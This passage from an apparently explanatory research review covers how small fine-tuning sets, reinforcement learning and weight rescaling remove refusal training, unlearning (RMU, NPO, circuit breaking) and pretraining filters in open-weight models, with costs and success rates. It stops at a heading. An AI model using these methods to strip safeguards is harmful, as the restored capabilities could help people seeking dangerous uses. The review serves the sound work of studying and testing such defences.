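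The full defence also adds noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so that a model pushed towards them produces gibberish. Therefore, not all of its success is evidence about coverage. The defence was weaker when the attacker's requests differed greatly from those the defender had prepared for, and about 14% of answers were then harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples before reinforcement learning could also restore some harmfulness, but it reduced the model's general abilities.

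Safety training can fail for the same reason. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that GRPO gets no signal towards safe answers if all the sampled answers to a dangerous request are equally unsafe. To fix this, it adds an explicit example of a safe response.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The coverage explanation remains an inference, because neither Eshuijs and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues trained the same models on both kinds of reward. Differences between the rewards could also explain the results. In Therapy Talk, the larger models' highest-rated answers to gameable users were often safe, so harmful answers offered these models less additional reward. In a deliberate attack, only harmful answers earn a high reward. Running Therapy Talk with a reward that no safe answer can satisfy would separate the two explanations.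 If the larger models still resisted, coverage would be the more likely cause.

Researchers also need to measure the initial rate of harmful responses directly, separately for each prompt and with thousands of samples instead of 100. An average can hide a few prompts that a model always answers harmfully. If coverage explains the buffer, models with lower initial rates should take longer to become harmful, and some that did not become harmful after training on 3,000 responses should do so after 30,000. Adding a few harmful responses from another model should remove most of the delay. This test would also provide the off-policy comparison that Eshuijs and colleagues lack.

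The ratings in their environments complicate these predictions because a slightly more encouraging answer can earn a slightly higher rating, so a model might become harmful in small steps without ever producing a fully harmful answer by chance. The late rise of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could reflect either a long wait for a rare response or a gradual drift. A record of its responses throughout training could show which.

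Developers can carry out the attack themselves before releasing a model, rather than rely on such predictions. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss, training it on biology and on hacking challenges. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The biology training included web browsing, so the model could look up information that its pretraining hadn't supplied.

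## Refusal training and unlearning undone by small fine-tuning sets

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. An attacker with a few example answers may need far less, because the examples already contain the behaviour that the model would otherwise have to find by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

The difference appears in how strongly each kind of training acts on a rare response. Suppose the model gives the wanted response with probability p, and training adjusts z, the response's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If that response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the average push on z is

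$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

If someone supplies the response as an example answer, training raises log p instead, and the push is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

When p is one in a million, the first push is about a millionth and the second is almost 1. A response's rarity therefore slows learning from a reward but hardly affects learning from an example of that response.

Fine-tuning on an example directly raises the probability of only that example's text. An attacker would gain little from ten examples if the model learned only those ten answers, so the danger depends on how far the model generalises from them.

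### Refusals removed by ten examples

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests, covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

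| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, it took five updates to the weights.

Fine-tuning on just ten harmless conversations that trained the models to put obedience first also raised the rate of harmful answers, from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged these conversations. Even Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The starting rates differ from those in the table because the models had different standing instructions.) The researchers suggest that the models may forget part of their safety training, or that training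 for helpfulness may work against it.

With 100 refusals added alongside the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still more than ten times its rate before fine-tuning.

GPT-4 rated answers on whether they broke the usage policies, not on whether their instructions would work. These results therefore show that fine-tuning made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but they are only weak evidence of the models' knowledge.

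### Newer models and defences

More recent open-weight models are no harder to change. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. They scored harm from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were.

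Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test of larger models, training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but less.

These results are more worrying because the limit on lost ability rules out badly damaged models. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would be of little use to an attacker.

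Five of the 21 models came with published defences, which train a model in advance to resist later tampering. The most effective was TAR, which simulates attacks during training. It lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended one scored about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues applied seven more defences themselves. Four of them, including one that builds on circuit breaking (training a model to disrupt its own harmful computations), changed the average score under attack by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models tested.

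Defences can still help against weaker attacks. When the attack was short and only 2% of its data was harmful, a defence called Booster, with its settings tuned against that attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help when a customer's dataset contains a little harmful material, but a determined attacker can use more harmful data.

Some defences fail even without any fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Their attacks altered the released model or the start of its answer, without further training. The share of HarmBench requests that a SEAM-protected Llama model answered harmfully rose from 1% to 93%. With TAR, the rate rose only from 29% to 33% on HarmBench, but from 4% to 62% on another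 benchmark. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, so they overstate the success rate of a single attempt.

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself has more options. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that keeps training the model on complete refusals while it is fine-tuned on a customer's data. This reduced the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The defence uses complete refusals because a model can begin to refuse and still produce harmful content. One fine-tuned model was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal on 32 requests, but it still produced harmful content for 22 of them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave this defence out.

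### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Ten examples can undo extensive safety training, possibly because the safety training changed the model very little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small change that redirects an existing capability without removing it.

They tested this on small models whose training data they controlled. They pretrained one model to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. When almost all the pretraining examples were about counting a's and only 0.1% were about counting b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that followed this pattern. The researchers concluded that it was still counting the a's and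 adding one. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to report the number of a's.

If b had been more common in pretraining and some fine-tuning examples broke the pattern, the model also did well on strings that didn't follow the pattern. The example answers therefore didn't fully determine what the model learned. When pretraining had covered the skill poorly, the model learned a shortcut that fit the examples but failed on other inputs.

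In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same final training to a model whose pretraining stories contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for two of the fine-tuned models, which began at the same rate.

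| Steps of training on twists | Fine-tuned model 1 | Fine-tuned model 2 | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Counting twists before the final training would not have distinguished these three models. The control then took about ten times as many steps as the other two to reach 44%, which suggests that they still had most of the ability. But the control had caught up by step 3,000, so leaving twists out of pretraining delayed the behaviour without preventing it. The figures are noisy (another model fell from 88% to 50%, then rose to 75%), and a model that can already tell a story can easily learn to add a twist.

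### What unlearning optimises

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Ideally, the model would then be indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model is expensive, so unlearning methods try to approximate that result by modifying the finished model.

A much-studied example is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it under the name CUT, along with a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The method needs a forget set, such as papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set of harmless text. It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes from a text. If M₀ gives the original model's activations and M those of the model in training, the first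 version of the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{forget}}\,\|M(x) - (M_0(x) + c\,h)\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\,\|M(x) - M_0(x)\|^2$$

The first term shifts the activations for dangerous text in a direction h. To find h, Li and colleagues give the original model two prompts, one calling it a novice in the subject and one calling it an expert, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. The constant c sets the size of the shift, and α sets the weight of the second term.

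This formula doesn't refer to the stored facts. A model can satisfy it by recognising a dangerous subject and disrupting its own activations, even if the facts remain elsewhere in the network. The released RMU model seems to work much like this. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe it as adding noise when it detects hazardous content, which makes it write gibberish.

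The method worked well by ordinary tests. The table gives the percentages that Li and colleagues report for two models. Each question has four options, so the score from guessing is 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biology questions: before | After | MMLU: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

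MMLU scores fell only slightly overall, but they fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the unlearning method does more than superficially hide the knowledge. But such classifiers can detect only what the model computes when it reads a question, so they could miss facts still stored in the weights.

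### Whether the removed facts return

Łucki and colleagues compared three modified versions of Zephyr-7B: the released RMU model, one trained with an unlearning method called NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse questions about the dangerous subjects. They counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that the test would measure knowledge even if the model would normally refuse. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

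| Biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After an intervention on the activations, with no training | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The retain set excluded the hazardous knowledge, so those ten examples could hardly have taught it. In this test, RMU protected the knowledge less well than refusal training did. NPO resisted the attack best, but it had reduced the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1% before any attack.

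Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test. They define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, a founding date of 1949 would have led to no predictable difference in the final weights. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information must be zero:

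$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute how much information a real model retains after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of different historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then train the model on 628 of the facts and test it on the other 157. If the model answers those correctly, it must still have had the information.

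Their main measure is the recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on what it was supposed to retain by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, every recovery rate was above 88%. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

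The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because guessing earns points. If the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%. Subtracting the 25% that guessing earns from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 80%, which still means that most of the knowledge survived.

The results differed for facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so little or nothing was recovered with those two. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, developers who test unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning will overestimate how well it removes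 facts learned in pretraining.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because a model could hide each fact in a different way. As a check, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid certain birthdays but still gave others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect at least some selective hiding.

Newer methods have made modest progress. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original biology scores after RMU unlearning. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted this better but still failed when the training text was related to the removed subject. A company that controls the model can easily reapply the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, but this doesn't help once the weights are public. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning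 Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and reports consistently lower recovery with a new method, even among models that had appeared to forget equally well before retraining.

### Revival or fresh learning

The common explanation for these results is that post-training makes a behaviour less likely but leaves the knowledge behind it in place. A rival explanation is that the attack teaches the behaviour again, and that large models learn quickly. On this view, unlearning may work, and the model's recovery reflects only the quality of the attacker's training data.

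In the main unlearning results, fine-tuning did not teach the models the answers. Ten examples from harmless text don't contain the answers to 1,273 questions about dangerous biology, and training on some historical dates doesn't reveal others. Deeb and Roger checked for leakage by taking a model that had never seen their invented birthdays and training it on most of them. It reached only 31.2% on the rest, even at its best setting. Łucki and colleagues also raised RMU's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing the weights, by altering only the text before each question.

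Refusals are less clear-cut, because harmful examples do teach the model to comply. The hundred examples that Qi and colleagues used could have taught this general habit, but not the content of answers to 330 other requests, which differs from one request to the next. In a related result, Tian and colleagues trained three models on 300 harmful examples. The models then complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, but simple classifiers could still use the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers trained new classifiers for each model, and these may have used information that the original refusals never depended on.

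The coverage coefficient doesn't distinguish a model that rarely complies from one that lacks the content. In the twenty-step example, a model that can produce the procedure but complies only once in a million attempts has about the same coefficient as one that always complies but has only an even chance of getting each step right. A few examples of compliance on any subject might be enough to make the first model give the procedure, but the second needs information about this particular procedure.

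The rival explanation, that fine-tuning teaches the model new knowledge, is stronger when the attacker has documents on the removed subject. When fine-tuning on related text defeats K-FADE, it may be reviving old knowledge, supplying new knowledge, or both, and the recovery score can't separate these effects. Jain and colleagues could separate them for plot twists because they had a model that had never seen any. For dangerous biology, the equivalent control is a model whose pretraining data excluded the subject.

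## Removing biology text before pretraining: the Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a pretraining corpus, trained several models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on the full corpus. They then fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. ICLR published the study in 2026, and in October of that year another group disputed its explanation.

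### The filter

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. To compile it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out terms from the papers on hazardous biology that make up the WMDP benchmark's forget set. They then counted how often each term occurred in these papers and in papers on general biology, and kept it only if at least 40% of the occurrences were in the hazardous biology papers. The list includes narrow terms such as "filoviruses" and some broad ones such as "bioinformatics".

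A document with fewer than two of these terms passes, and more than 90% of documents do. A small language model can then review the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text concerns the hazardous subject, and the filter removes documents whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Running the word search first saves computing, because most documents need no further review. Building and running the filter took at most 0.83% as much computing as training one model.

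In a test on labelled documents, the term list alone flagged 98% of those about hazardous biology, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The researchers therefore compared filters of different strictness.

| Filter | Rule | Removed from main training stage | Removed from final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Remove everything the term list flags | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | Same in the main stage; the small model reviews flagged documents in the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% |
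| Extra weak | The small model reviews flagged documents in both stages, with a much higher threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The strong and weak filters each removed about 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main stage, and the extra weak filter removed about 3.9 million.

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. For the filtered models, a little of the text was repeated to reach the same total. Since the architecture and training settings were identical, differences between the models should come from the data, apart from random variation between runs. The project's pretraining ran under a $476,000 computing contract, a tiny fraction of the cost of a leading system.

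### Harmless questions about a dangerous subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which cover only background knowledge and are harmless in themselves. Models can often guess the answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions.

The researchers therefore used two stricter tests. One drops the 405 questions that all three language models guessed correctly, which leaves 868 multiple-choice questions. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each answer option separately. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

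The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which modifies a finished model. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes the activations for hazardous text while preserving those for harmless text. RMU pushes the hazardous activations in one chosen direction, whereas circuit breaking makes them perpendicular to what they were before, to try to scramble whatever the model computes about the subject. In a variant, the researchers added latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the activations during training in ways chosen to draw out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to withstand this.

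EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists the scores before any fine-tuning. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group whose members led the pretraining. The last column averages the scores on four tests of general knowledge and language understanding.

| Model | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
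| Extra weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 30.0% | 23.9% | 58.0% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
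| Strong filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

When the researchers judged the answers separately, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, the weakly filtered model 9, and the strongly filtered model 10, so both filtered models kept about half of the measurable knowledge. Seeing the options together may let a model use general biology to rule some out.

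A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing those flagged by the term list. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

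The extra weak filter achieved about 60% of the strong filter's effect while removing about a ninth as many documents from the main stage. A developer unwilling to lose 8% of the corpus could therefore still remove much of the knowledge.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, the weakly filtered model 44.8%, and the strongly filtered model 43.2%. The weakly filtered model's higher average score comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on one reading test, LAMBADA. Scores on that test are sensitive to small changes in training. They also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained the models on multiple-choice documents, so the gain is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

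The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the stricter multiple-choice test and 46.3% when the researchers judged its answers separately. Because the unfiltered model started lower, filtering could reduce the Deep Ignorance scores on these tests by only 18 and 11 points before they reached chance. A model with more knowledge of general biology might work out more of what the filter removed.

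### Fine-tuning on harmless and hazardous text

Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking looks at least as good as filtering. To test whether the hazardous knowledge was absent or only hidden, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of unrelated Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the model's biology scores rose even though WikiText hadn't taught it the answers. The filtered models' scores didn't change. The circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge, while the filtered models had little or none to recover.

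The researchers also trained the models on the forget set itself, making two passes through its 24,453 papers over up to 10,000 steps. This is a demanding test of the filter because the benchmark's questions are based on papers in this set. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level early in the training. The filtered models' scores also rose, but O'Brien wrote in a forum post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that they remained "well below the no-filtering baseline". Adding circuit breaking to filtering strengthened the defense slightly at most.

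Earlier studies of comparable safeguards had used 3,000 steps or fewer, and had usually broken the safeguard much sooner. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, uses the word "resistance" instead of "robustness" because the team doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. One run of the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to pretrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more.

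Deep Ignorance suggests that obtaining the data may be an attacker's main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and they contain only harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Documents that would help someone build a weapon may be harder to find or write. But nobody has measured how much effort it takes to assemble such documents, or how many an attacker would need.

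The filter's term list and training examples came from the same collection of papers as the attack data and the test questions, so the researchers knew very precisely what to remove. A developer might not have this advantage, because an attacker could want knowledge that the developer hadn't thought to label. The shared collection also helped the attack, since a real attacker's data might match the test less well.

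O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the forget set's papers with wrong facts, then added the rewritten papers to the final training stage. The model improved slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test during later fine-tuning, but the false documents often raised its biology scores before any attack. The researchers suspect that text with the right vocabulary helped the model use shortcuts in the questions. If so, a small rise in these scores after fine-tuning on real papers may not reflect new knowledge either.

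### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering a corpus removes facts about a subject, but the model can still read about it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. The model is tested "closed-book", where it sees only the question, and "open-book", where the prompt also contains the abstract.

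The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book version but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book version. It had learned general biology and reading comprehension from the rest of the corpus, and the abstract supplied the missing fact.

Circuit breaking does much better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the facts come from. A filtered model with circuit breaking often failed the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted attempts to draw out correct answers better than filtering alone, both when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers and when the researchers disturbed the model's activations.

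But no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. The fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, so the model can process the subject again, and the abstract supplies the facts that filtering withheld. Filtering makes fine-tuning less effective at teaching facts, but this attack only needs fine-tuning to restore the model's ability to read about the subject, which filtering never removed.

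How much this helps an attacker depends on the material they can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document could also read it without the model. The open-book test also supplied the right abstract each time, and answering a question from one paragraph is much easier than combining many documents into a working procedure. So the result shows that filtered models can use hazardous facts, but not that they would be as useful to an attacker as unfiltered ones.

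A company that keeps its model's weights private could use the same ability to its advantage by training a filtered model and giving only trusted researchers access to a database on the removed subject. If the company released the weights, it couldn't enforce this restriction, because it couldn't control what strangers put in the prompt.

### Why filtering doesn't remove a disposition

Filtering seems to work much less well against harms that require little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained to follow instructions. One had been trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues used five kinds of attack to make the models comply with harmful requests. A language model graded the responses on whether the tested model tried to comply and whether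 its answer was correct and specific.

Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the ordinary one. With harmful examples in the prompt, the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable than the ordinary one. Maini and colleagues had also found that filtering could make a model more vulnerable to some attacks, and suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

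O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this idea applies only to dispositions. A precise scientific fact appears in only a small part of a corpus, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Being rude or agreeing to a request requires no particular fact, and a model can assemble such behaviour from language found throughout the corpus.

The evidence for this distinction is still thin. The two experiments differed in model size, filter and test, and only the models tested for compliance had been instruction-tuned. A cleaner comparison would remove a body of facts from one copy of a corpus and examples of a disposition from another, train a model on each, and attack both models in the same way.

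### Why zero information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Suppose a filter worked perfectly and the model's weights contained no information about the harmful documents. It would be natural to expect the model to relearn the subject slowly, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that this doesn't follow. They use mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing is no help in guessing another. Let D be a randomly drawn set of harmful documents and Θ the weights after training. If the filter removes all of D, and the remaining text was drawn independently of it, then

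$$I(D;\Theta) = 0$$

The proof uses the fact that models with different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x for an input x. The output is x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts a and b separately, each in proportion to its effect on the output, so a small step changes the product a × b in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the second model initially learns about 50 times as fast.

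Large language models allow similar changes. They use an operation called attention, which multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to decide which earlier words matter. If someone scales up all the queries and scales down the keys by the same factor, the products stay the same, and so does everything the model writes. In general, if a matrix A rescales the weights θ without changing the model's function, gradient descent on the rescaled model has the same effect as the following update to the original weights:

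$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, A^{-1}A^{-\top}\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Ordinary gradient descent lacks the factor A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, which speeds up learning in some directions and slows it down in others.

Rescaling doesn't change the mutual information, because anyone who knows A can convert either set of weights into the other. A guarantee that depends only on mutual information must therefore promise the same minimum number of steps for every rescaled version. It can promise no more than the fastest version needs:

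$$B(I) \le \inf_{g}\, \tau(T_g\theta)$$

B is the promised minimum, T_gθ stands for the rescaled versions of the model, and τ is the number of steps a version takes to relearn.

This would still allow a useful guarantee if even the fastest version were slow. To rule that out, Rosati and colleagues construct a model that relearns in one step. The input X is either 1 or −1, and the harmful task is to output X. The model outputs aX and has a = 0 at release, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves a to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Its developer could have trained the rest of its weights entirely on harmless text, so it also has zero information about the harmful data. A guarantee for every model with zero information has to cover this one, so it can't guarantee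 that relearning takes more than one step.

Suppose the model instead outputs abX. If it starts with a = 0 and b = 1, it also relearns in one step. But if both weights start at zero, the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent never changes them. None of these models' outputs contain information about X at release, so the lack of information doesn't determine how quickly they learn.

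General pretraining can prepare a model for a task it has never been trained on. Rosati and colleagues illustrated this with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. A pretrained model that had not been trained on two categories of news article learned them in 75 steps, while a network with random weights hadn't learned them after 1,000. After the researchers removed the categories from a model, it took an average of 252 steps to relearn them, though in one run rescaling cut the time from 280 steps to 25.

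The one-step example assumes much of this preparation, since the model can already compute X and only needs to connect it to the output. The attacker's data also supplies the rule. If the harmful facts were unrelated to one another and to the rest of the corpus, like the random birthdays that Deeb and Roger invented, a model with no information about them could learn only those in the attacker's data, however quickly it trained. Removing information therefore limits what the model can add to what the attacker already has, even though it doesn't slow learning.

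Real biology lies between these extremes. Hazardous facts have much in common with harmless ones, so a model trained on a filtered corpus still learns things that help it learn the removed subject. The zero-mutual-information condition doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a particular sample of documents, not the whole subject.

### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then rescaled the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one without changing what either model computed. They fine-tuned the released and rescaled versions on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions with their answers and tested them on the other 100. Each result is the average of three runs of 293 updates.

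| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. Another rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the text about hazardous biology. The paper's introduction concludes that the resistance effects O'Brien and colleagues found are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that they depend on which weights are used to represent the same function. The discussion is more cautious and says that filtering may still slow an attack, but that the results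 rule out a guarantee based on information alone.

The cautious reading fits the results better. Accuracy on the training questions shows only that a model can learn answers it has seen. Held-out accuracy is more relevant, and the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% on the held-out questions, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling closed about 60% of the original gap. The remaining 6-point gap is uncertain because there were only 100 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The three runs don't reduce this uncertainty, since they all used the same held-out questions.

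The comparison is also uneven. Rosati and colleagues chose a rescaling that helped the filtered model and one that hurt the unfiltered model, but report none that helped the unfiltered model. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. The rescaled unfiltered model's held-out score of 42.7% is also hard to interpret. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of questions before any fine-tuning, so besides slowing training, this rescaling may have caused it to damage the model.

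Rosati and colleagues also used different data from O'Brien and colleagues, training on questions and answers from the benchmark itself rather than on scientific papers. Models can guess the answers to some of these questions without reading the questions, so some of the held-out improvement may come from learning shortcuts. This could help explain why a few hundred steps had such a large effect when thousands of steps on papers had left the filtered models below the unfiltered one.

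Even so, the test shows a weakness in the original evidence. Rescaling takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no data, so any attacker who knows about it can use it. In the simple example with two weights, an attacker could get much the same effect by taking larger steps. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning should therefore hold for the fastest attack that researchers can find. O'Brien and colleagues say that better attacks would probably recover more. Repeating the test with papers as the training data, thousands of steps, and the best rescaling for each model would show how much of the filter's advantage remains.

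### Slowing an attacker's training on purpose

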